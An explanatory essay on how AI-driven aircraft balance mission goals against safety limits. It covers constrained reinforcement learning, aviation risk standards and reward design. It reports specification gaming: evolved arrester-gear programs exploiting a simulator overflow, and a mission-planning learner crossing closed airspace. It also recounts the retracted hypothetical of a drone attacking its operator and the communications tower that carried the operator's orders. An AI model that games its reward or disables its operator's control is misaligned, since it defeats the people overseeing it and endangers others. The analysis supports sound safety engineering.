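# How an AI-driven aircraft trades mission objectives against safety constraints, and how compliance can be shown

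## What does an AI-driven aircraft have to trade?

On an AI-driven aircraft, software rather than a pilot selects some or all of the manoeuvres and route changes during a flight. Engineers write part of that software by hand and may produce the rest by training a model on data or in simulation. The people responsible for the aircraft give it a job and set limits, such as how much fuel it must keep, how close it may come to other aircraft and where it may not go. On most flights the aircraft can do the job within the limits. When it can't, it has to compromise one or the other, and people have often settled which before take-off, sometimes without noticing.

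This example and its numbers are invented. An uncrewed aircraft is carrying blood to a hospital 30 minutes away. The hospital wants the blood within 35 minutes of take-off for a patient in surgery. The operator requires the aircraft to land with at least 20 minutes of fuel left. Halfway there, with 40 minutes of fuel remaining, a storm appears across the route. A long detour goes through clear air, and a shorter one crosses airspace that the authorities have closed because helicopters are fighting a fire there.

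| Choice | Arrival | Fuel left | Cost to the mission | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on through the storm | 30 min | 25 min | None, if the aircraft gets through | Loss of control, with harm to people below |
| Detour through clear air | 42 min | 13 min | Blood 7 minutes late | No margin for a strong headwind or a blocked landing pad |
| Cross the closed airspace | 34 min | 21 min | None | Collision with a helicopter |
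| Turn back | None by air; a van takes two hours | 25 min | The delivery fails | Little for anyone near the aircraft, much for the patient |

Pressing on is probably the most dangerous choice, yet it meets the deadline and the fuel rule, so it satisfies every written requirement unless one covers storms. The detour breaks a rule but may well end without incident. The danger in the closed airspace depends on where the helicopters are, which the aircraft may be unable to sense.

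### The basic terms

A mission objective is the result a flight is meant to produce, here delivering blood to the hospital within 35 minutes. A safety constraint is a condition the flight must meet, such as keeping a fuel reserve, and the limit is its numerical value, here 20 minutes. Deferral means turning back or not setting out. The policy is the rule that turns what the aircraft senses into an action. It can be a list of if-then statements, but on an AI-driven aircraft it is often a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers.

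Reinforcement learning is one way to find good values for those numbers. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, explain it as learning by trial and error which sequence of actions returns the most reward, where the reward is a score that the designers define. The software flies a simulated aircraft, the simulator scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Control engineers have long done something similar when they choose a control law that minimises a cost. In Hobbs and Li's comparison, the control law corresponds to the policy and the cost function to the reward, with the sign reversed.

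For the blood flight, the designers might award points for a delivery and deduct points for lateness and for using reserve fuel. The AI is trained on these points without being given the designers' reasons for them.

Whether the AI keeps learning in service also matters. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays as its designer left it, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service. A learned policy may still behave unexpectedly, but it is the same policy that engineers tested.

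### Four places to set the balance

People can set the balance between mission and safety in the requirements, before anyone trains or codes the system. Hobbs and Li give the example of Auto GCAS, which takes control of a fighter to stop it hitting the ground. Its requirements came in a fixed order: do no harm, do not interfere, and last, prevent collisions, which is the system's purpose. A blood-delivery operator could write a similar list, with the safety of people on the ground and other aircraft at the top and punctuality at the bottom.

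The training objective can also contain a trade-off. A reward that deducts points for both lateness and low fuel sets an exchange rate between minutes of delay and minutes of fuel reserve, even if the requirements don't include one. Hobbs and Li treat the reward as a form of specification and warn that a mistake in it can produce unintended behaviour.

A third option is the system architecture, meaning which component can overrule which. In a run-time assurance design, a simple, verified monitor checks a complex controller and overrides it when the aircraft nears a limit. On the blood flight, such a monitor could keep the aircraft out of the closed airspace whatever the neural network's output. The balance between mission and safety then depends on which limits the engineers set in the monitor and how early it overrides the controller.

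Finally, the acceptable risk may depend on each flight's task. A dispatcher might accept more risk for a bleeding patient than for a routine restocking of the hospital's refrigerator. Hobbs and Li include variable risk tolerance among their design principles for this sort of reason. Missions differ in which interventions are unwelcome, so somebody needs to be able to adjust the parameters.

Different people usually make the choices in these four places, and those choices can conflict. Suppose the requirements rank the fuel reserve above punctuality, but the reward deducts more for seven minutes of delay than for seven minutes of missing reserve. Training will push the policy towards the reward's ranking, and the written ranking will have no effect unless a monitor enforces it or a test catches the mismatch. Eding Yi, in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions*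 (2026), asks who defined the priorities, who approved them, and who had the power to change them.

### How aviation expresses acceptable risk

Aviation safety rules allow some risk. They grade each possible failure by how bad the result would be, and require worse results to be rarer. For airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) uses five grades.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
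|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

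A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The figure comes from some rough arithmetic that British officials did for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

Checking that all the catastrophic failures together stayed under this total proved impractical. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

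10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The billion-hour figure applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA also says that the figure is not an accident-rate goal, and that meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. In addition, no single failure is allowed to lead to catastrophe. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to extend the figure from airliners to air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

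The US military also combines severity with probability, but its severity scale includes financial loss. Under the standard that Hobbs and Li reproduce, a mishap is catastrophic if it causes a death, a permanent total disability, severe and irreversible environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The crash of an expensive uncrewed jet in an empty desert can therefore receive the same severity rating as a fatal accident.

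Neither scale settles the choice on the blood flight, because nothing on the aircraft has failed. The civil table would help an engineer decide how reliable the flight computer must be. But it doesn't cover the danger to the patient if a fully working aircraft turns round, and it can't be used to compare seven minutes of delay with seven minutes of fuel.

### How pilots make the trade

On a crewed aircraft, the pilot makes this comparison. Much of it happens within the rules, as when a pilot loads extra fuel or accepts a delay to stay farther from a storm. The law also allows for cases where following the rules would be worse than breaking them.

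Section 91.3 of the US aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in part 91, the general operating rules, "to the extent required to meet that emergency". If the FAA asks for a written report, the pilot must send one. Under the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), a pilot who uses this authority to deviate from an air traffic control clearance must also notify controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

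If a pilot were flying the blood delivery and the storm closed in from behind, leaving the closed airspace as the only way out, the pilot could cross it and explain afterwards. If the way home were still clear, the same crossing would be much harder to justify, because the emergency would be in the operating theatre and not in flight. On a plain reading, section 91.3 lets the pilot break the rules to save the aircraft and the people it endangers, but not to complete the delivery.

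The section contains no list of emergencies. It relies on a person to recognise one and to answer for the decision later. Under the FAA's roadmap, AI may have some control over flight functions but is not accountable for anything, and responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer as automation takes over a pilot's tasks. The designer of the blood aircraft must therefore decide in advance what counts as an emergency and which rules may then be broken. Otherwise, the aircraft may follow a rule in an emergency when any pilot would break it.

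Yi proposes sorting decisions by how much authority people delegate to the software. It could make some decisions alone, would need a human's confirmation for others, and could make some emergency decisions alone, subject to later review. The emergency arrangement resembles section 91.3, except that the people facing the review would not have made the decision in the air.

### Working as intended, and being safe

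An AI-driven aircraft can do what its designers wanted and still be unsafe. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that safety should be kept separate from system requirements, as safety engineers do. Requirements express what the stakeholders want the system to do, while safety concerns the harm it can do to its surroundings, even when it meets its requirements perfectly. Safety analysis starts from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and then assesses the risk of each from its probability and severity.

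Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car move into the appropriate lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make anyone travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement every time and still force other drivers off the road.

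The blood aircraft can go wrong in the same way. If its designers ranked delivery above everything else, it could fly into the storm and crash on a house while doing exactly what they designed it to do. But an aircraft that turns back at every dark cloud may harm nobody on the ground and still be useless to the hospital.

Good designers write safety requirements into the specification and check that the aircraft meets them, but this covers only the hazards that somebody has thought of. Khlaaf argues that complex systems produce unexplored hazards even when the specification is well meant, so a separate risk assessment remains necessary. This seems right, and machine learning makes the case stronger because, as Khlaaf points out, the design of a learned model determines how it learns, but not what it learns. A trained policy can depart from the designers' intent, or it can do what they intended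 and still create a danger they overlooked. A team that checks only for departures from intent will miss that danger.

### Who lets software decide in late 2026

The most visible examples are military. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In June, the defence company Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract to supply these jets with its Hivemind software, which can change the route and respond to unexpected conditions under human supervision. A February statement from Shield AI (2026) mentioned rerouting around no-fly zones, which is similar to the choice on the blood flight.

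Tests have moved quickly since then. In early October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to one of the jets, a YFQ-44A, and its software carried them out (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that month that another type had flown fully autonomously for the first time, and that the Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. By November, Hivemind had flown several of the jets in formation (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

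Software made decisions during these flights, but it was not necessarily learned software. Shield AI did not specify in either statement how much of Hivemind came from training. The X-62A, a modified US fighter used for research, is a clearer case. In May 2024 a neural network flew it through mock combat with the Secretary of the Air Force on board, according to Zacharias (2024) in *Agility Matters*. AI-enabled systems now fly mock dogfights routinely, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

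In civil aviation, the best-documented uses of machine learning advise a pilot. An example in the FAA's roadmap is ACAS X, the newest airborne collision avoidance standard, which uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning. It normally leaves the manoeuvre to the crew. The Swiss company Daedalean built a neural network that spots nearby traffic in camera images. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected certification by early 2025. In mid-2025, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told the journalist Alex Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA. Yi wrote in September 2026 that air taxis may be among the first passenger aircraft to fly without a pilot on board to make or supervise every decision. At that time, the FAA was still using simulations with human participants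 to study how air taxis could share airspace and airports with conventional aircraft.

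## What can it mean to put safety before the mission?

An operator's request to put safety before the mission is too vague for engineers to implement. It could mean that each violation deducts points, that violations must stay rare, or that no mission justifies any added risk. Engineers can write the request as a formula in at least five ways, and their choice can determine whether the aircraft takes off.

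Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) compare three of the five in a small example in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, a paper on software that plans military missions. A planner must choose one of the same three options in each of two equally likely situations, A and B. For the blood delivery, these could be a calm day and a stormy one.

| Option | Mission reward | Violation rate in A | Violation rate in B |
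|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Deferral | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

In the formulas below, R is the mission reward from a flight, and C is 1 if the flight breaks any safety constraint and 0 otherwise. E[ ] is the average over all flights, so E[C] is the violation rate. Scoring every violation as 1 is a choice, and it ignores severity. Under the 15% fuel minimum in Bagci and colleagues' planner, a flight that lands with 14% adds as much to the violation rate as one that loses the aircraft.

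A policy optimized only for the mission always takes the risky plan, and 60% of flights break a safety constraint. Bagci and colleagues worked out what happens under three kinds of 5% cap. The figures below for penalties, strict priority and altered numbers extend their example and are not from their paper.

### A penalty for each violation

An engineer can deduct points whenever a flight breaks a constraint:

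maximise E[R] − w × E[C]

The weight w is the amount of mission reward subtracted for each violation. In B, the risky plan scores 1.0 − 0.6w, the cautious plan 0.8 − 0.1w, and deferral 0.3. The cautious plan beats the risky plan once w passes 0.4, and deferral beats the cautious plan once w passes 5. In A, the cautious plan never breaks a constraint, so it scores highest at any weight above one third, and deferral never beats it.

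For any weight between 0.4 and 5, the best policy flies the cautious plan in both situations. Above 5, it still flies the cautious plan in A but defers in B. An engineer could raise the weight from 0.41 to 4.9, nearly twelvefold, without changing the aircraft's behaviour, but a slightly larger weight would ground it on every stormy day. As the weight rises, the violation rate in B drops from 60% to 10% and then to zero, and no weight makes a policy in between the single best choice.

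### A cap on the average

Instead of pricing violations, an operator can limit how often they happen:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

This is an expected-cost constraint with cap d. The underlying model is a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system moves between states, and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The constrained version adds one or more costs and caps the average of each.

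With a cap of 5% on the average violation rate, the best policy flies the cautious plan in both situations and earns a mean reward of 0.80. Its average violation rate is exactly 5%, which meets the cap, but all the violations happen in B, where the rate is 10%.

Because flights in A have no violations, the policy can violate the constraint in B and still meet the average limit. The more common A is, the higher the violation rate in B can be. If B made up only a quarter of flights, the best policy would fly the risky plan on a fifth of its flights in B. The violation rate there would double to 20%, while the average stayed at 5%. An operator that trained a policy for a schedule with more calm flights could therefore make its stormy flights more dangerous.

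This reflects a general result from Eitan Altman's book on constrained MDPs, restated in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020). Without a cap on the average, a single policy is best from every starting point, but with a cap, the best policy can depend on how often the system starts in each situation.

How the designer counts violations also matters. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write the constraint. They differ in whether they cap an average or a probability, and whether they apply to a whole run or to each step.

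Two policies can spend the same average time in closed airspace but have different violation rates. Suppose each policy flies 100 times. If one flight under the first policy spends ten minutes there, and ten flights under the second spend one minute each, both policies average 0.1 minutes per flight. They would both pass or both fail a cap on average minutes, although their violation rates are 1% and 10%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of humanoid and flying robots, draws the same distinction between capping an average cost and requiring the robot to stay in a safe set throughout with a given probability.

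A designer can still limit the probability of a violation by capping the average. Wachi and colleagues explain that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of time steps spent in unsafe states. Capping that number at 0.05 per flight therefore guarantees a violation rate of at most 5%. But the cap also rejects some acceptable policies. With one-minute steps, it would reject the policy with the single ten-minute incursion, which averages 0.1 unsafe steps per flight but has a violation rate of only 1%.

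### A cap in every scenario

To stop calm flights from paying for stormy ones, the operator can apply the cap to each type of situation separately:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C in scenario z] ≤ δ for every scenario z

A scenario is a type of situation whose details vary from flight to flight, and δ caps the violation rate in each one. The example has two scenarios, A and B. A per-scenario constraint of 5% rules out flying the cautious plan every time in B. But a policy could fly it half the time in B and defer the other half. Its violation rate there would be 5% and its mean reward 0.55. If it also flies the cautious plan in A, the overall mean reward is 0.675.

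This policy meets the constraint but leaves the 5% allowance in A unused. An optimiser could use that allowance by flying the risky plan on one flight in twelve in A, which raises the overall mean to about 0.683. An operator who sets a 5% cap probably wants violations to be as rare as possible and never above 5%, but an optimiser will allow violations up to the cap if they raise the mean.

Mixing in B means that two identical aircraft could meet the same storm with the same fuel, and one would fly on while the other turned back, because a random number came out differently. Szepesvári points out that random choices are hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect accountability and explanations. But forbidding them lowers the best mean reward in the example from 0.683 to 0.55. In general, finding out whether any policy without random choices meets the constraints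 is also NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

A per-scenario constraint also averages within each scenario, so whoever defines the scenarios decides which flights it averages together. Suppose half the storms in B are moving away, and the cautious plan never breaks a constraint in those. Its 10% rate in B then means it breaks a constraint in 20% of the others.

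### A cap on every decision

The operator can remove the averaging altogether:

c(s, a) ≤ δ for every situation s and every action a that the policy may choose

Here c(s, a) is the probability that action a leads to a violation in situation s. The policy can no longer offset the cautious plan in B with deferrals, so it must always defer there. It still flies the cautious plan in A, and the mean reward falls to 0.55. If the cap is 5% throughout, a policy that meets it on every decision also meets it in every scenario and therefore on average, as Bagci and colleagues note, but the reverse does not hold.

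That ordering relies on each mission being a single decision, as in their planner. An aircraft that makes 20 decisions in a flight, each with an independent 5% chance of a violation, has a 64% chance of at least one violation. A policy that chooses an action every second would need a far smaller cap per decision, or a cap on the whole flight as well.

Some limits can be checked without estimating a probability. Software can check before take-off whether a planned route crosses closed airspace, and Bagci and colleagues' planner removes such routes for its main group of aircraft before the policy chooses one. This check covers only the plan, so an aircraft could still stray into closed airspace, depending on what happens during the flight.

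Somebody has to estimate c(s, a) for limits of that kind. A learner that can't establish that the cautious plan is safe in A will also defer in A, and earn 0.30 with a perfect safety record.

### Strict priority

Taken literally, putting safety first means comparing options on safety alone and using the mission only to break ties:

minimise E[C], then maximise E[R] among the policies that tie

Researchers call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. In A, the cautious plan and deferral tie at zero violations, so the cautious plan is chosen for its higher reward. In B, deferral has the lowest violation rate, so deferral is chosen. The mean reward is 0.55, the same as with a cap on every decision.

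Even a tiny risk can break this agreement. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) expresses strict priority as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every option that is certain to be safe. Suppose the cautious plan in A carried a one-in-a-million risk of a violation instead of none. Deferral would then be the safest choice in both situations, so under strict priority the aircraft would never fly and the mean reward would fall to 0.30. The cap on every decision would still give a mean reward of 0.55. A penalty would ground the aircraft in A only if its weight exceeded 500,000.

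Strict priority for safety would keep every aircraft in the hangar, because every flight carries some risk and a parked aircraft carries less. Even the FAA's strictest requirement, which covers catastrophic failures of an airliner, allows about one such failure per billion flight hours. In the air, the mission would count only when two options were exactly equally safe, which almost never happens. If turning back were safer than delivering the blood by one part in a million, the patient's need would have no influence on the decision. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that cannot trade off against each other, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

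Strict priority works better where the measure of safety is coarse. If the measure is only whether a planned route crosses closed airspace, many routes tie, and the aircraft can choose the one that best serves the mission. Strict priority also always produces an answer. If a storm leaves the blood aircraft with no option below a 5% risk, a 5% cap on every decision rules out everything, while strict priority selects the least dangerous option.

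A safety threshold combines the advantages of a cap and a priority order. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a version in which a policy that misses the threshold ranks below any safer policy, while policies that meet it are ranked by mission performance alone. This seems closest to what most operators mean by putting safety first. They want the aircraft to carry out the mission while keeping risk below an agreed level, and to take the safest available action if none meets that level.

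Training a policy to follow a priority order is difficult. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms for strict priority, proved that they converge on the right policies, and used them to impose safety constraints. However, Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods as heuristics that lack guarantees and sometimes fail to reach the goal. The difficulty arises because the Bellman equation, which much of reinforcement learning uses to calculate a decision's value from the value of what follows, does not apply to these methods.

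### Can a single reward express a constraint?

The same three options lead to very different flights, depending on the instruction.

| Instruction | Choice in A | Choice in B | Mean reward | Violation rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of safety | Risky | Risky | 1.00 | 60% |
| Penalty, w between 0.4 and 5 | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| Penalty, w above 5 | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |
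| 5% cap on the average | Cautious | Cautious | 0.80 | 10% |
| 5% cap in every scenario, with mixing in B | Cautious | Half cautious, half defer | 0.675 | 5% |
| 5% cap on every decision | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |
| Strict priority | Cautious | Defer | 0.55 | 0% |
| Strict priority, one-in-a-million risk in A | Defer | Defer | 0.30 | 0% |

A penalty weight between 0.4 and 5 leads to the same choices as the cap on the average, and a weight above 5 leads to the same choices as the cap on every decision. Engineers may therefore need only the right weight, not caps. Under the computer scientist Richard Sutton's broader reward hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. If that is right, a well-designed reward could replace any safety constraint.

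Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward usually can't express a cap or strict priority. They considered the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Such a reward can rank all possible policies in the same order as a rule that combines several objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A cap or strict priority amounts to a weighted sum only in trivial cases, such as a cap that every policy already meets.

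Four policies from the example are enough to show the problem for a 5% cap on the average.

| Policy | Mean reward | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious in A and B | 0.80 | 5% |
| Cautious in A, defer in B | 0.55 | 0% |
| Cautious in A and B, except risky on 1 flight in 25 in B | 0.804 | 6% |
| Defer in A and B | 0.30 | 0% |

Flying the cautious plan in both situations should rank above deferring in B, because both policies meet the cap and the cautious one earns more. A penalty with weight w produces this ranking only if w is below 5. Deferring everywhere should also rank above the policy with the 6% violation rate, because the latter breaks the cap. That requires w to be above 8.4, so no weight gives both rankings.

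Skalse and Abate allow an important exception. Some reward will make a given policy the best, provided that the policy makes no random choices and does not depend on the past. They care more about the full ranking because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. With a weight of 3, the policy that breaks the cap scores 0.624, close to the best possible score of 0.65. Training could produce that policy, and its score would give little sign that it breaks the cap.

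The exception also doesn't cover policies that mix flying and deferring at random. If the operator lowers the cap on the average to 4%, the best policy in B flies the cautious plan on 80% of flights and defers on the rest. A learner with a weight below 5 would always fly, and one with a weight above 5 would always defer. At exactly 5, flying and deferring score the same, as does every mixture of them, so the score can't guide training to the right mixture. The underlying reason, which Szepesvári gives, is that with a single reward at least one of the best policies makes no random choices.

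Szepesvári's remedy is to keep adjusting the weight during training, raising it when the policy exceeds the cap and lowering it otherwise. In a small simulation, this worked when the weight adapted faster than the policy. When the policy adapted faster, it kept swinging between extremes. The policy adapts faster in nearly all the published methods of this type that Szepesvári had seen.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out five conditions on preferences and prove that, under their reading of the hypothesis, a single reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five hold. Caps on averages break two of the conditions, independence and continuity.

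Independence means that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option should not reverse the preference. B on its own, with a 5% cap, violates this. It ranks deferral above the cautious plan, which has a violation rate of 10%. But if the planner first tosses a coin, which changes nothing about the flight, and always defers on tails, the cautious plan becomes the better choice for heads, because the overall violation rate is now 5% and the reward is higher.

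Continuity means that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Strict priority for safety breaks this condition because it rejects every gamble that includes the unsafe outcome. Shakerinava and colleagues show that it can still meet the other conditions. As a result, some policy is best from every starting point and needs no random choices, which may not be true under a cap on an average. This makes strict priority simpler in theory than a cap, but the aircraft would never fly, because every flight carries some risk.

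A cap on the violation rate may still be rational in aviation, though Bowling and colleagues' proof might suggest otherwise. The cap is a rule for many flights that outsiders can check against the records, and it need not express anyone's preference about a single flight. Penalties also rest on a contestable assumption. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward can encode only goals that people can compare and measure on a common scale. A designer who sets a penalty has already put minutes of delay and the loss of a life on the same scale.

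Some safety constraints concern what an aircraft could still do, and these are harder to put into a reward. The 20-minute fuel reserve on the blood flight stands in for one of them, that the aircraft should always be able to reach somewhere to land. Skalse and Abate study a similar instruction, always to be able to return to the start. They prove that a reward can express this instruction in any one known environment, but no single reward can express it in every environment. The designer has to work out which states allow a return and write that list into the reward. If a landing site then closes, the list is wrong, and an aircraft with its full fuel reserve may be unable to reach anywhere to land.

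## What goes wrong when safety is a weight in a score?

A policy trained with penalties can earn a high score by doing something the designers didn't want. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns points for covering users on the ground. The drone can collect points by hovering near them while its battery runs dangerously low.

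Forgotten penalties can do as much damage as badly chosen ones. Suppose the blood aircraft loses a point for every minute it flies on its fuel reserve, and the designers forget to deduct anything for a crash. Once the aircraft is using the reserve, crashing would stop the deductions.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In one, the scoring is flawed, so the system can earn points without serving the intended purpose. In the other, the training environment has a bug or gap that lets the system bypass the task. Fixing flawed scoring usually means changing what earns points, while fixing a flawed environment usually means repairing the simulator.

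Newer kinds of AI, such as language models that reason step by step, have the same problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the problem continues after training, because a model in service can also exploit flaws in the task description it receives.

### Programs that exploited a simulator fault

*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes an early aviation case, a runway system that stops a landing aircraft by catching it with a cable and braking the drums the cable unwinds from. A computer produced the system's control programs by imitating evolution. It tested 1,000 programs in a simulator, combined and randomly altered the best ones, and repeated this for 200 generations.

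Each program's score was a sum of penalties, and a perfect program scored zero. The aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, with no more than 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable and no more than 2.8 g on the pilot. The force on the aircraft's hook also had to stay within its structural limit. A program that let the aircraft run past 335 metres received at least 80% of the maximum penalty for that requirement. The other 20% depended on the aircraft's speed at that point, so a program that almost stopped the aircraft scored better than one that hardly braked.

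Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, tell what went wrong in this work. Feldt, who is one of the co-authors, had expected a good program to take many generations. Nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They were commanding such an enormous braking force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. (Lehman and colleagues set the story on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's paper describes a runway.)

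A heavier penalty for excessive force would not have helped, because the simulator recorded a force of zero, and any weight multiplied by zero is zero. Only repairing the simulator could fix the problem. Feldt (1998) calls the test environment "a single point of failure", because every program depends on it for its score.

Programs also traded one requirement against another without exploiting any fault. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, analysed 400 evolved programs on 10,000 simulated landings each. Some kept the pilot's deceleration lower but overran more often, and others did the reverse. A sum of penalties permits either trade, but the consequences differ greatly. The programs often exceeded 2.8 g only slightly, whereas an overrun meant the aircraft had not stopped.

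In half of the settings, Feldt had doubled the maximum penalty for excessive deceleration, from 1,000 to 2,000 points, to give it priority. After seeing the results, Feldt suggested taking the conflict back to the client. If stopping heavy, fast aircraft mattered more, the client could allow slightly more than 2.8 g.

### The "rogue drone" story of 2023

The best-known story about an aircraft exploiting its score is hypothetical. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In the story, a human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, which kept the drone from earning points, so it attacked the operator. When the trainers deducted points for that, it attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

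Nobody had run this simulation. In a notice published on 2 June by the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, Hamilton admitted he had misspoken and called the story a thought experiment from outside the military (Full Fact, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), the notice added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

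As a thought experiment, the story illustrates a real weakness of penalties. Each penalty makes one unwanted way of earning the points less attractive and leaves the others unchanged. If the points are worth enough, the designers have to think of every such way and penalize it.

They could instead change how the drone earns points. If it scored only for targets that the operator had approved, silencing the operator would not raise its score. This works only if the software doesn't treat silence as approval. Otherwise, the drone could again raise its score by cutting the link.

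The story can't show how likely any of this is, because nobody trained a policy and there are no results. A policy could learn such behaviour in simulation only if the simulator let the drone attack its own side, the refusals stopped after the attack, and the policy happened to try the attack during training.

The experts DefenseScoop interviewed were sceptical. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, did not think it could have happened as described. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, said that learning systems do surprising things, often because they take instructions literally or find a loophole, but seldom because they understand the situation and turn on their controllers. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing.

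### Working out a score's exchange rates

Designers can spot a bad trade before training by calculating the score's exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome makes up for a loss in another.

Bagci and colleagues published the full scoring formula for their military mission planner. A mission earns up to 0.40 for the share of target value it destroys, up to 0.35 for the share of crewed aircraft that survive, and 0.02 for timing. It loses up to 0.10 for time within range of air defences, 0.08 for lost uncrewed aircraft and 0.05 for fuel used.

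Losing one of four crewed aircraft therefore lowers the score by a quarter of 0.35, or 0.0875. Destroying another 22% or so of the target value would offset that loss, since 0.0875 divided by 0.40 is about 0.22. The table applies the same calculation to other outcomes, with everything else unchanged. These figures follow from the published weights but are not in the paper.

| Outcome | Cost in points | Target value that makes up for it |
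|---|---|---|
| Losing one of four crewed aircraft | 0.0875 | 22% |
| Losing one of six crewed aircraft | 0.058 | 15% |
| Spending another tenth of the mission within range of defences | 0.01 | 2.5% |
| Using another tenth of the fuel, on average | 0.005 | 1.3% |
| Landing one of six aircraft with 14% fuel instead of 16% | 0.0002 | 0.04% |
| Entering closed airspace | 0 | 0% |

The score counts the fraction of aircraft that survive, so losing one lowers the score less as the group grows. The number of people on board doesn't affect the score. There is also no separate penalty for falling below the 15% fuel minimum, so dropping from 16% to 14% lowers the score by the same amount as dropping from 60% to 58%.

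Bagci and colleagues wrote the fuel minimum, the airspace rule and a minimum survival rate as separate constraints. They also trained a learner on the score alone. Its recommended plans broke at least one constraint in 1,325 of 3,000 test missions (44%), and 1,000 of these violations were entries into closed airspace.

In one scenario, the learner crossed a closed border on every test mission after each of three separate training runs. Staying on the permitted side would have lowered its score by about 0.035 points, the amount that 9% of the target value adds to the score. Deducting more than 0.035 points for crossing would have made the permitted route score higher.

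A missing penalty matters most where breaking the rule would raise the score. The lack of a penalty for low fuel did little harm. Across all the learners in the study, policies broke the fuel minimum in only 10 of 42,000 test missions, probably because few plans used enough fuel to come near it.

### The same kind of test on driving rewards

A score can also rank whole trips wrongly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked this for self-driving cars by reviewing 19 papers that used reinforcement learning and studying ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to score two imaginary trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked.

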